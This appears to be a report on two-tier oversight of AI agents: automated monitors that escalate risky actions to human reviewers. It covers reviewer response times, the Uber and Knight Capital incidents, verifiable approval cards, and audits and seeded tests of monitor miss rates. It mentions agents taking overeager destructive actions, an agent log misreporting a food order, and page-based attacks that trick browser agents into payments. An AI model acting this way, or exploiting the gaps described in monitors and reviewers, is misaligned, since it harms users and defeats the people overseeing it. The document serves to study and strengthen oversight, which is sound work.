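In Fatmi's tests on a single workstation, the software took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to decide on an action. When 500 simultaneous requests for the same action were waiting for one approval, half received the result within 2.1 milliseconds of its arrival, and 95% within 8.4 milliseconds. By default, the software runs an action only once however many duplicate requests arrive, so a reviewer doesn't have to answer an agent's repeated requests one at a time. These were a vendor's tests of its own prototype and involved no human reviewers, but they suggest that software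 need not add much delay. The delays to worry about are then the time it takes to notify the reviewer, the wait in the reviewer's queue, and the time the reviewer needs to understand the request.

### How often a person will be too late

A veto window needs to be longer than the median response time, because half of the responses would arrive too late if the two were equal. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have a formula for estimating how much longer it needs to be.

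Hannaman and colleagues developed this model, called human cognitive reliability, in 1984. It estimates the chance that a control-room crew has not responded by time t:

chance of no response = exp(−[((t ÷ T) − B) ÷ A]^C)

T is the median response time, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power that follows. A, B and C depend on whether the crew is carrying out a practised routine, following a known rule or working out an unfamiliar problem. The formula applies once t ÷ T exceeds B. In the model, nobody responds before then.

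| Kind of task | A | B | C | No response after twice the median | No response after three times the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised routine | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Known rule | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 12% | 3% |
| Unfamiliar problem | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 19% | 8% |

One can check the parameters by setting t to the median, by which time half of the crews should have responded. All three sets give 50%.

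A difficult escalation is most like an unfamiliar problem. For such problems, if reviewers take a median of 10 minutes to answer an alert, about 19% of cases would still be unanswered after a 20-minute window and about 8% after a 30-minute window. Reducing that to 1% would require a window of about 58 minutes.

In the running example, about 17 dangerous actions a day reach reviewers. Under an act-unless-vetoed rule with a 20-minute window, about three of these would run each day because nobody had answered, nearly as many as the monitor misses. Under a hold-until-approved rule, none would run for that reason. These figures assume that every reviewer who answers in time decides correctly, which the evidence on approvals gives little reason to expect.

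A worked example from a nuclear station shows how much the choice of curve matters. If the automatic shutdown fails, the crew has about 79 seconds to shut the reactor down by hand. Crews take about 25 seconds in ordinary conditions, and an allowance for stress raises this to 32. The estimated chance that the crew doesn't respond in time is 0.3% if analysts treat the task as a practised routine, and nearly 13% if they treat it as an unfamiliar problem. Analysts don't have firm rules for choosing between these categories, although the choice can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

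The result also depends heavily on the median response time. If the median is 15 minutes instead of 10, a 20-minute window leaves 35% of cases unanswered instead of 19%. An organisation should measure its own response times before relying on a figure like this.

Experiments gave the model only limited support. Its curves came from data on crews in nuclear simulators, and the Electric Power Research Institute later tested the model in a larger set of simulator trials. The results did not support dividing responses into three curves by the kind of thinking involved, and the institute's later method groups responses by the kind of signal the crew receives. Critics also object that the model uses the same curve for a crew that never notices an alarm and one that notices but works slowly.

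None of those crews was reviewing an AI agent's commands, so the percentages are rough illustrations. The general pattern is more believable, because a few hard cases usually take much longer than the rest. Those may well be the cases where the organisation most needed a person.

### Detection and the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

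| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar first detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and begins a one-second hold on braking |
| 0.2 | The hold ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

This case illustrates the detection term. The sensors picked up the pedestrian early, but the system needed 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds to determine that the car was going to hit her. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A monitor can likewise have all the data it needs and still be late to interpret them correctly.

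The one-second hold then used up most of the remaining time. Uber had added it out of concern that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to check the danger while the operator took control, but it did not alert her. The hold was dangerous because it delayed braking, which was the protective action.

If the operator did nothing, Uber's car responded most weakly in the worst emergencies. It braked if braking within its set limits could still avoid a collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Uber changed this after the crash.

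The operator's inattention also contributed to the death. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. Investigators found that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or lessen its impact, according to METRO Magazine. Uber's design relied on the operator to watch the road without waiting for an alert. She had almost no time left when the system recognised the emergency, seconds after an attentive operator could have begun responding.

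### Notification at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had much more time to prevent its trading losses on 1 August 2012. According to the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market. A setting that switched on the new software also switched on an obsolete program still on that server. The program kept sending orders without registering that the market had already filled them.

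Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that named an error in the obsolete program. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. In terms of the inequality, detection worked and the firm had 89 minutes before the losses began, but notification never finished.

An organisation should measure notification time from when its software sends an alert until a particular person acknowledges it. Measuring only the time the software takes to send the message would have shown almost no delay at Knight. If nobody acknowledges the alert within a minute or two, the system can try someone else or fall back on its default.

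After the market opened, Knight had too little time to stop the server. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, though the losses would not have grown evenly. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account combined trades from several sources. Their main risk-monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits that people were supposed to watch.

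Knight's system kept trading unless someone stopped it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that would stop the orders. The unwanted positions reached about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold. An automatic stop at even ten times the limit would have prevented nearly all of this without anyone having to understand the fault first.

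Knight's staff also made things worse by reversing the most recent change before they understood which part of it had failed. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and the obsolete program then started on those servers too. An undo button for agents therefore needs to be tested in advance, and stopping further actions is often a safer first response than trying to restore an earlier state.

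### Allowing time to understand

Nuclear regulators assume that a crew will need a long time to understand what has happened after an alarm. Design rules therefore require automatic systems to keep a station safe without the crew's help for the first minutes, and for 30 minutes in some countries. Even 30 minutes is not especially generous. On the curve for unfamiliar problems, a crew with a median response time of 10 minutes would still have about an 8% chance of not having responded by then.

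An organisation can give reviewers more time by delaying the harmful effects of an agent's actions by default. A storage service can keep deleted files for 30 days before destroying them, and a company can send payments in batches instead of instantly. The organisation then doesn't need a reviewer to respond quickly or the monitor to recognise every dangerous deletion. These delays require more storage and slow down payments, but they will often cost less than keeping extra reviewers on duty.

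### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Sometimes an automatic system can give people more time only after the trouble has started. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. The E-mini, a contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies, also fell.

According to the exchange's account in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the exchange's software automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel most kinds of order during the pause, but the software did not match buyers with sellers. When trading resumed, the price stopped falling and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

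The pause illustrates the right-hand side of the inequality. No person could have recognised and stopped a half-second fall, but the software postponed further losses until more buyers arrived. According to the CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, the pause is meant to stop one automatic sale from triggering the next. Trading resumes by default if nobody responds, and a false alarm delays it by five seconds, which is less disruptive than most holds on an agent's actions.

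Duffy was executive chairman of the company that owned the exchange, and he gave this testimony five days after the crash while recommending the same kind of pause for other markets. He pointed out that some individual shares without this protection kept falling for minutes. That comparison is suggestive, but many of those shares also had fewer buyers to begin with. The regulators' staff investigation supports the basic account. Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010) quotes the investigation's finding that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause, after which prices stabilised.

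Five seconds may have been enough because the market needed only new orders, not an explanation of the fall. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Traders would need time to read the news and decide what it meant before they could sensibly buy or sell. A pause on an agent's actions has the same limitation. Five seconds may be enough for a second program to check who owns a job, but not for a person to review a migration.

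If an action can't wait for a person to think, the person has to decide beforehand how to respond. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, tested this idea on AI agents that had to answer an on-screen prompt before it disappeared. A response counted as successful only if it was correct and in time. With 650 milliseconds to respond, agents that worked out an answer after the prompt appeared succeeded in 21 of 42 trials. Agents that had prepared a response to each possible prompt, and only had to recognise which one had appeared, succeeded in 33.

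These tests were of software, so they don't measure how much preparation would help a human reviewer. But a reviewer can decide in advance that the system should pause any deletion of more than 50 jobs, and software can apply that decision in milliseconds. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Dong and colleagues likewise concluded that prepared responses work best when people or software can list the possible actions in advance, and that deciding at the time works better when they can't.

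## What a reviewer must understand to judge an escalated case

When nobody has foreseen a danger, the reviewer has to work out what the agent is doing, which may take longer than the veto window allows.

The comprehension gap is the difference between what a reviewer must understand to judge a case and what the reviewer can understand in the time allowed. It is separate from inattention, as with Uber's operator, and from slow reaction, as with Knight Capital's response to its warning emails. Knight's senior staff faced a comprehension gap once the market had opened, because they could see that something was wrong but couldn't tell where it came from. A louder alert or more rest would not have helped them find the source.

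One way to tell these problems apart is to give an alert reviewer the same case with no time limit. If the decision improves, the window was too short. If the reviewer still can't judge the case after an hour, they lack some knowledge or information, and a longer window won't help. Most of the approvals in Anthropic's tester study were probably due to inattention, since the commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them.

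### Four questions about every case

To judge an escalated action, a reviewer needs to know what it does, what it is for, and what happens if it proceeds or is stopped. These questions are easy to answer for the agent that tried to delete a job on a shared cluster. The command deletes one job, and its purpose is to cancel the user's own work. If the deletion proceeds and the job belongs to a colleague, the colleague loses that work, whereas stopping the deletion means the user's job runs a little longer. The reviewer can decide the case by looking up who owns the job.

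A reviewer can usually tell from a command's text only what the action does, and sometimes not even that, as Wu and colleagues found with the build command that could delete source code. The action's purpose depends on what the user asked for, and its consequences depend on other systems and people that the agent may never have looked at. Approval prompts seldom describe the downside of refusing, though a reviewer who is short of time may need that information most.

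### Forty minutes of checks in a ten-minute window

Suppose an agent is reorganising a company's customer database. It has copied every customer's address into a new table and now proposes to delete the old address column. The monitor flags the deletion, which will run in ten minutes unless a reviewer stops it. The times in this example are invented.

| Question | What the reviewer has to check | Minutes |
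|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Read the script and confirm which database it will change | 8 |
| What is it for? | Find the user's request and see whether it covered deleting the old column | 5 |
| What follows if it proceeds? | Find every program that still reads the old column, and test the backup | 20 |
| What follows if it is stopped? | Check that the company's software works with both copies in place | 7 |

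It is better for a reviewer to start at the bottom of this list. After seven minutes, the reviewer knows that the software runs normally with both copies in place, so stopping the deletion does little harm, and that is enough reason to stop it. A reviewer who started at the top would know exactly what the command does after ten minutes but would still have no basis for a decision. The reviewer needs all four answers to approve an irreversible deletion but may need only one to refuse it.

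The rule for choosing a default on silence can also help here. If waiting until tomorrow costs the team $200, refusing is better when the potential harm is more than 24 times that, or $4,800. Losing every customer's address would probably cost far more.

The reviewer could responsibly stop the action, put it on hold and finish the checks, or pass the decision to the person who runs the database. The agent could also rename the column instead of deleting it, which would reveal any program that still needs the column and would be easy to reverse. But it would be irresponsible to approve the deletion just because the script looks well written and time is running out.

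The case is harder if stopping does harm too. Suppose the seven-minute check shows that the software is rejecting orders until the migration finishes. The reviewer then has three minutes to choose between two risks without understanding either well. The sensible course is to prefer the mistake that the company could repair, which here means stopping the migration. Stopping would lose a few dozen orders, but continuing might lose the addresses for good. The organisation should record that the reviewer decided without full understanding, so that nobody later cites the decision as evidence that the migration was unsound.

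More reviewers would help only a little. If four people took one question each, the slowest would still need 20 minutes.

### Inferential distance

Whether this takes forty minutes depends on the reviewer as well as the case. Someone who maintains the company's invoicing program might know immediately that it still reads the old column.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, described this kind of difference in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). LessWrong's glossary entry *inferential distance* defines the term as the number of steps or concepts a person has to share before the listener can understand the point. In Yudkowsky's example of a short distance, a hunter-gatherer who finds an oasis only has to tell the others where it is, because they already know what an oasis is and why they would want one. He argues that people evolved among listeners like these,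 so they expect short distances and explain too little, typically going back one step when the listener needs two or more. The evolutionary explanation is speculative and the essay offers no data for it, but most people who have had to explain their job to a stranger will recognise the problem.

In the migration, the reasoning from the command to the harm might have five steps:

1. The command deletes the old address column.
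2. The nightly invoicing program still reads that column.
3. The invoicing program's code is in a repository that the agent never searched.
4. The agent's check for remaining uses of the column therefore missed it.
5. Tonight's invoices will go out without addresses.

An alert that reads "irreversible change to a live database" takes the reviewer only as far as step 1. The person who maintains invoicing already knows step 2 and can go straight to step 5. A security analyst has to find out about the invoicing program, with no particular reason to think it exists.

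This problem is harder than the one Yudkowsky wrote about, where the explainer knows the conclusion and has to lead the listener to it. When the monitor escalates the migration, nobody may have reached the conclusion yet, because the agent is treating the column as unused and the monitor has only examined the command. A clearer explanation from either would not help, so somebody has to investigate whether the column is in use.

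A reviewer's distance from the answer also varies by question. The user who gave the agent its task is the best person to ask what the deletion is for, but may know little about invoicing. The person who runs the database can better judge the consequences of the deletion, but has to guess its purpose. An organisation that sends every case to whichever reviewer is free will often choose someone who is far from all four answers.

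### What the monitor can pass on

A monitor can send the reviewer the raw record of what the agent did, a summary, its reason for flagging the case, a recommendation, or some combination. Each saves the reviewer some work but also requires some trust.

| What the reviewer receives | What it is good for | What the reviewer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | Checking any detail, given enough time | The record being complete |
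| Summary | Getting a quick idea of the task | Whoever wrote it having noticed what matters |
| Reason for the flag | Knowing where to look first | The monitor having spotted the real danger |
| Recommendation | Deciding at once | The monitor's judgement of the whole case |

Even the raw record may be incomplete. Many agents produce their own log, and if an agent starts a helper script, the log may show that the script ran but not what it did. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that records events from outside the agent's process, so it also captures what these scripts do. The resulting record is more complete but longer.

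A monitor's reason for flagging a case can be correct and still mislead the reviewer, who may check only that concern and miss another problem. If the monitor flags the migration because the script lacks a backup step, the reviewer may check for a backup, find a good one and approve the migration, even though the invoices would still go out without addresses.

A recommendation tends to bias the reviewer toward agreeing with it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested how people use advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. On three sets of tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. Explaining the advice didn't improve their performance further, but it made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

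This matters for escalation because a reviewer is most useful when the monitor is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer would reject 60% of the monitor's wrong recommendations without an explanation and 50% with one. The explained version might feel more helpful and take less time, but it would let more of the monitor's mistakes through. Bansal and colleagues did not study commands waiting for approval. As a precaution, reviewers can write down a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, although an urgent case may not allow time for this.

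### Reading an agent's record

Recent experiments have tested whether people can find an agent's mistakes from an account of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its actions alongside screenshots.

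In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none arrived at the correct answer. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order, although the cart contained only two.

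The second study compared different ways to summarise a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, though they took longer with the checklist. The study used different tasks for each format, which may explain some of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart showed little except the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

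In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 using the ordinary record. The published averages imply that this small gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers. Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

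The researchers suggest that the green ticks beside requirements may have added to this false confidence, since a requirement got a tick whenever the agent's record listed it as met. The samples are small, and the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain. Still, people spent nearly four minutes on each question and missed almost half of the errors, even though these were consumer questions that needed no special knowledge. The five minutes allowed for each review in the staffing example therefore seem too short for a database migration.

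When the agent asked for approval, several participants also wanted to propose an alternative, but the software only let them accept or reject the action. A reviewer who can only choose "approve" or "stop" can't easily report that the case is beyond them, so an escalation should include an option for "I can't judge this in time".

Extra checking helps only if the reviewer knows what to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 attempts at programming tasks in which the code had a defect that produced no obvious error. In 23 attempts, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check the code. These checks might miss a defect in, say, the rules for refunds. Some people had evidence of the defect in front of them and still did not oversee the task successfully. Participants' oversight improved in the second round, so practice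 may help.

### Facts taken from the system itself

A monitor can instead look up facts that don't depend on the agent's account. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval prompt built from such facts, for agents that operate a web browser. Ordinary prompts describe an action in the agent's words or in text from the web page, and an attacker may be able to influence both.

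The card shows the type of action, the destination, the recipient, the amount and any file to be uploaded, all taken from the form that the browser is about to submit. The browser displays the card outside the web page so the page can't change it. The default is to deny the action. If the person approves, the software checks the recipient and amount again as the request leaves the browser and aborts the request if either has changed.

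The software also compares the facts with what the user typed. It adds a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is trying to submit something. In one test, a button labelled "Save draft" would have sent a payment of 5,000. The card showed a transfer, the amount and a recipient the user had never named.

Across 293 trials with five AI models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step and 72% of the time with a prompt based on the web page's own label. With the card, none succeeded. Agents completed 77% to 80% of legitimate tasks in all three conditions. However, the reviewer was simulated and denied every action that came with a warning, so the result is evidence that the warnings appeared when they should have, but not that a tired person would act on them.

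A card for the migration could list the database, the number of customers affected, the time of the last tested backup and every program that had read the old column in the past month. The database's log can supply the list of programs in seconds. The reviewer would then see the invoicing program on the card instead of having to discover it, which could save most of the 20 minutes spent on consequences.

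But somebody has to choose the facts beforehand, and a plausible choice can miss the one that matters. For example, a log of the past month would not show a program that prepares tax forms every January. The browser card can cover less, because the recipient and the amount are often enough to decide on a payment. For a migration, the reviewer can learn from the card what the action does and get some evidence about what follows, but still has to interpret that evidence.

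### Coming to a case cold

A reviewer usually sees only the moment when the monitor raised an alarm, though the agent may have been working for hours before it. In research on aircraft and power stations, situation awareness means a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Operators tend to lose it when they only watch automation do the work.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then continue without it when it failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss was most likely caused by the change from actively working on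 a problem to passively receiving answers.

Their participants had been following the task before the system failed, but a reviewer in a tiered design may never have heard of it and so starts with less context. Reviewers could get that context by watching every agent, but then there would be no reason to have a fast monitor.

*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Twelve were concerned about losing their understanding of the code, and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. The sample is small, and the survey recorded concerns rather than measuring how well people understood their code. Still, it suggests that even the person who set the task may have an outdated understanding of the code by the time an escalation arrives.

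Reviewers can decide faster if they have already discussed the plan with the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the work, long before there is an action to approve. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 respondents preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. If the agent had presented the migration plan the day before, a reviewer could have spent the forty minutes on it without delaying any work. At the final prompt, the reviewer would only have to check whether anything had changed.

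### Agents that defer to a mentor

So far the monitor has decided when to involve a person, but theorists have also studied agents that decide this themselves. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can defer to a mentor, which then chooses the next action. The mentor may be a person or a program already known to be safe.

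The agent considers many possible models of how the world works and gives each one a probability, which it updates as it learns. It then keeps the most probable models until together they cover more than a chosen share of its belief, called β. An agent with a β of 0.99 is "99% pessimistic". For each plan, the agent finds the lowest reward it could expect under any of the models it has kept, and it prefers the plan whose worst case is best:

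pessimistic value = the highest, over all plans, of the lowest expected reward under any kept model

To decide whether to defer, the agent picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each is. It estimates the reward if that mentor acted in that world, and it asks the mentor if:

estimated value of the mentor's actions > pessimistic value + a random positive number

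All values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent's best plan has a pessimistic value of 0.4 and the mentor's estimated value is 0.7. If the random number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the agent has a 15% chance of asking the mentor. If the pessimistic value is zero, the agent always asks. A value of zero means that every plan could lead to disaster under some model the agent considers plausible.

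In the migration, the agent might still take seriously a model in which another program needs the old column and deleting it ruins everything. The deletion then has a worst case of zero. The agent will choose a plan with a better worst case if there is one, and otherwise it will ask.

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor. The probability that it asks falls towards zero. And with enough pessimism, it will probably never be the one to cause an event that has never happened before, even if its designers could not have described that event. The chance that it keeps to this for its whole lifetime is at least:

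1 − (1 − β) ÷ w

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to a world identical to the real one except that the event ends all reward forever. If w is 1%, a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing, a β of 0.999 guarantees at least 90%, and a β of 0.9999 guarantees at least 99%.

These results require that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's real behaviour, and that the event be simple enough for those models to detect. The agent as described needs too much computation to run except in very simple settings. Cohen and Hutter also give no limit on how long the questions take to become rare.

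Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough, in a precise sense, for the agent to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. In the algorithm from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks, among other reasons, when it has never seen the mentor choose the intended action in a similar enough situation. An organisation could similarly escalate a type of deletion that no reviewer has approved before.

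### What an urgent question asks of the mentor

An urgent escalation makes several of Cohen and Hutter's assumptions about the mentor harder to meet. The agent's long-run performance is only as good as the mentor's, and the safety theorem excludes actions the mentor chooses. If a hurried reviewer deletes the address column, the theorem still holds, because the agent did not cause the loss. The theorem also stops covering a repeat of that loss, because it is no longer unprecedented.

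In the theory, nothing changes while the mentor decides, and the mentor's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. A person with ten minutes will have read only part of that history, and orders may be failing in the meantime. The agent also learns what to expect from its mentor by observing the answers to earlier questions. If the mentor had plenty of time for most of those questions, the agent may overestimate how good the mentor's judgement will be on an urgent one.

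The falling number of questions is a success in the theory, but a mentor who hears from the agent twice a year will lose most of their situation awareness between questions. The mathematics allows for the mentor to get worse, in which case the agent is guaranteed only to do at least as well as that worse mentor.

Cohen and Hutter's mentor also has an easier job than most reviewers, because the mentor chooses an action while a reviewer has to judge one the agent has chosen. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might never accidentally cause a complicated failure by their own actions, yet not recognise a series of actions that leads to it. An engineer who would never have planned to delete the column might still approve the deletion as the last step of an agent's long, orderly plan. When there isn't time to understand that plan, the reviewer can do what the mentor does and choose an action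 they understand, such as leaving both copies of the addresses in place until morning.

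## How to test whether both tiers work

Reviewers can be cautious only about the cases the monitor sends them. In the running example, about 3.4 dangerous actions a day run without being flagged, and the review team never learns of them unless someone discovers the harm another way. The review log therefore makes the monitor seem to miss nothing, because every dangerous action in the log is one the monitor caught.

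The log doesn't show the reviewers' mistakes either, because an action that a reviewer wrongly approved looks the same as the hundreds they rightly approved. To measure the monitor's or the reviewers' miss rate, an organisation has to look for errors. It can check a sample of the actions the monitor allowed, or plant dangerous cases and count how many get through.

### Auditing what the monitor allowed

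In a random audit, someone examines a random sample of the actions that the monitor did not flag. The auditor has no deadline, can see what each action did, and can question the person who requested it.

About 99,600 actions a day go unflagged, and roughly one in 29,000 of them is dangerous. An auditor who checked 29,000 unflagged actions would find one dangerous action on average, but would have a 37% chance of finding none. At five minutes per action, this would take about 2,400 hours.

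An audit that finds nothing still provides some information, and statisticians use the "rule of three" to calculate how much. If n randomly chosen actions include no dangerous ones, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the rate is r, the chance that all n actions are harmless is:

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−r × n)

The chance that the audit finds nothing drops to 5% when the rate times the sample size, r × n, reaches about 3. At any higher rate, the audit would find something more than 95% of the time.

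The table applies the rule to the running example, in which the monitor catches 16.6 dangerous actions a day.

| Actions audited, none dangerous | Highest plausible rate | Dangerous unflagged actions a day at that rate | Monitor's miss rate at that rate | Hours of auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 299 | 95% | 83 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 | 64% | 833 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 37% | 2,500 |
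| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 | 15% | 8,333 |

The agents propose only 20 dangerous actions in every 100,000, so an audit of 1,000 actions provides almost no evidence about whether the monitor works. It would find no dangerous actions about 82% of the time even if the monitor were switched off. An audit of 100,000 actions could confirm an acceptably low miss rate, but the organisation would probably have moved to a different model by the time people finished it.

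The rule also holds only if the auditor recognises every dangerous action. If auditors notice only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n. People often miss rare targets in search experiments, so someone looking for one case in 29,000 will presumably overlook many.

Auditors can review fewer cases for each miss they find if they sample where misses are concentrated. At auto mode's error rates, about 2.1 of the 3.4 missed dangerous actions are among the 8,100 actions that the first stage flags and the second stage clears. An auditor who samples only from those will find a dangerous action about once in 3,900 cases. The other 1.3 are spread over about 91,500 actions that neither stage flags.

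Suppose the organisation audits 2,000 actions from each group and finds no dangerous ones. By the rule of three, the cleared group could still contain up to 12 dangerous actions a day, and the unflagged group up to 137. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the unflagged actions, and auditing more of the cleared ones would not reduce it.

Jarmak illustrates a related problem with 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A representative sample of 100 contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 items of each kind, one missed defect changes it by only 2.5 points. But defects are then far more common in the sample than in real work, so estimating the overall error rate requires weighting the results by the real proportions.

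A small, ongoing random audit is worthwhile because it can reveal a kind of danger nobody thought to look for. A few hours a week, spent mostly on irreversible actions, would be reasonable. The organisation shouldn't present a clean result as proof that the monitor works.

### Seeded test cases

A seeded test plants cases whose correct answer is already known. Planting dangers measures misses with fewer cases than a random audit, in which nearly every action is harmless. If a monitor catches all of 100 seeded dangers, the rule of three puts its miss rate on dangers of that kind below about 3%.

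*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends planting artificial failures, known bad outputs, and replays of near misses among the cases that people review. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, wrote the framework for Australia's industry department and published it that August.

A planted case tests both tiers only if it enters before the monitor. Suppose the organisation plants 100 dangerous actions at that point, the monitor flags 83, and reviewers stop 50 of those. The monitor has missed 17% of the actions, the reviewers have missed about 40% of those flagged, and half of the 100 would have gone ahead. Even with 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's miss rate runs from about 11% to 26%.

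Planting a case directly in the review queue is quicker but tests only the reviewers. The organisation should choose cases that the monitor would have flagged. Otherwise the test measures how well reviewers handle cases that would never reach them.

A test case must not do any damage if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's tester study ensured this by changing only the text on the screen. A working organisation needs a bit more preparation, because a careful reviewer who looks up the owner of a fictitious cluster job will find that the job doesn't exist and know it is a test. The organisation could create a worthless job under a colleague's name and have an agent appear to propose deleting it.

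Test cases also use up part of the escalation budget. Adding 20 a day to the running example's queue raises the average time to a decision from about 10 minutes to about 12. It more than doubles the number of dangerous cases that reviewers see, from 17 a day to 37. People catch a larger share of dangerous cases when those cases are common, so reviewers may do better during the test than they did before it. Planting test cases continuously solves this problem and may keep reviewers more alert, provided they learn afterwards which cases were planted and whether they got them right.

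### Whether seeded cases resemble real ones

Seeded cases are often easier to catch than real ones, because the people who write them can only include dangers they have thought of. Auto mode missed 5.7% of artificial leaks but 17% of real overeager actions. An organisation that tested only with the leaks would therefore expect about 1.1 dangerous actions to get past the monitor each day, when the real number could be three times that.

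Real incidents make useful test cases, but the ones an organisation knows about are mostly those somebody caught, so a test built from them can mislead. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a program that scores breast X-rays from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for the older version. Among cancers that appeared after a clear screening result, it gave the top score to 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A test using only the cancers found at screening would have shown a clear improvement but not the lack of progress on the cancers people had failed to find.

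An organisation can make a seeded case realistic by taking an ordinary harmless action and changing one fact to make it dangerous, such as who owns a job. It can also put the unchanged original in the queue, so that reviewers who refuse everything don't score well. It can then compare how long reviewers spend on seeded and real cases. If they decide the seeded ones unusually fast, they have probably learned to recognise them.

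Even a realistic set of test cases covers only the dangers its designers included, so its miss rate is an estimate for those dangers only. Random audits are a better way to look for others.

### Signs that the human tier is failing

Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more activity than people can properly review. They warn that it can set in long before any particular failure gets through, so an organisation has to watch the reviewers' work directly. They suggest tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time per case, the escalation rate, the override rate and the detection of seeded errors.

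Four measures are especially useful for judging the quality of reviews, although each can mislead if read alone.

| Measure | Worrying sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Decisions on complicated cases within seconds | People who take longer can still miss the error |
| Override rate | Reviewers release everything that the monitor flags | A high rate is correct when most flags are false alarms |
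| Detection of seeded errors | A fall during a shift or from month to month | Seeded errors may be easier than real ones |
| Accuracy at normal load, compared with unlimited time | A large gap between the two | It leaves out errors that people miss even with unlimited time |

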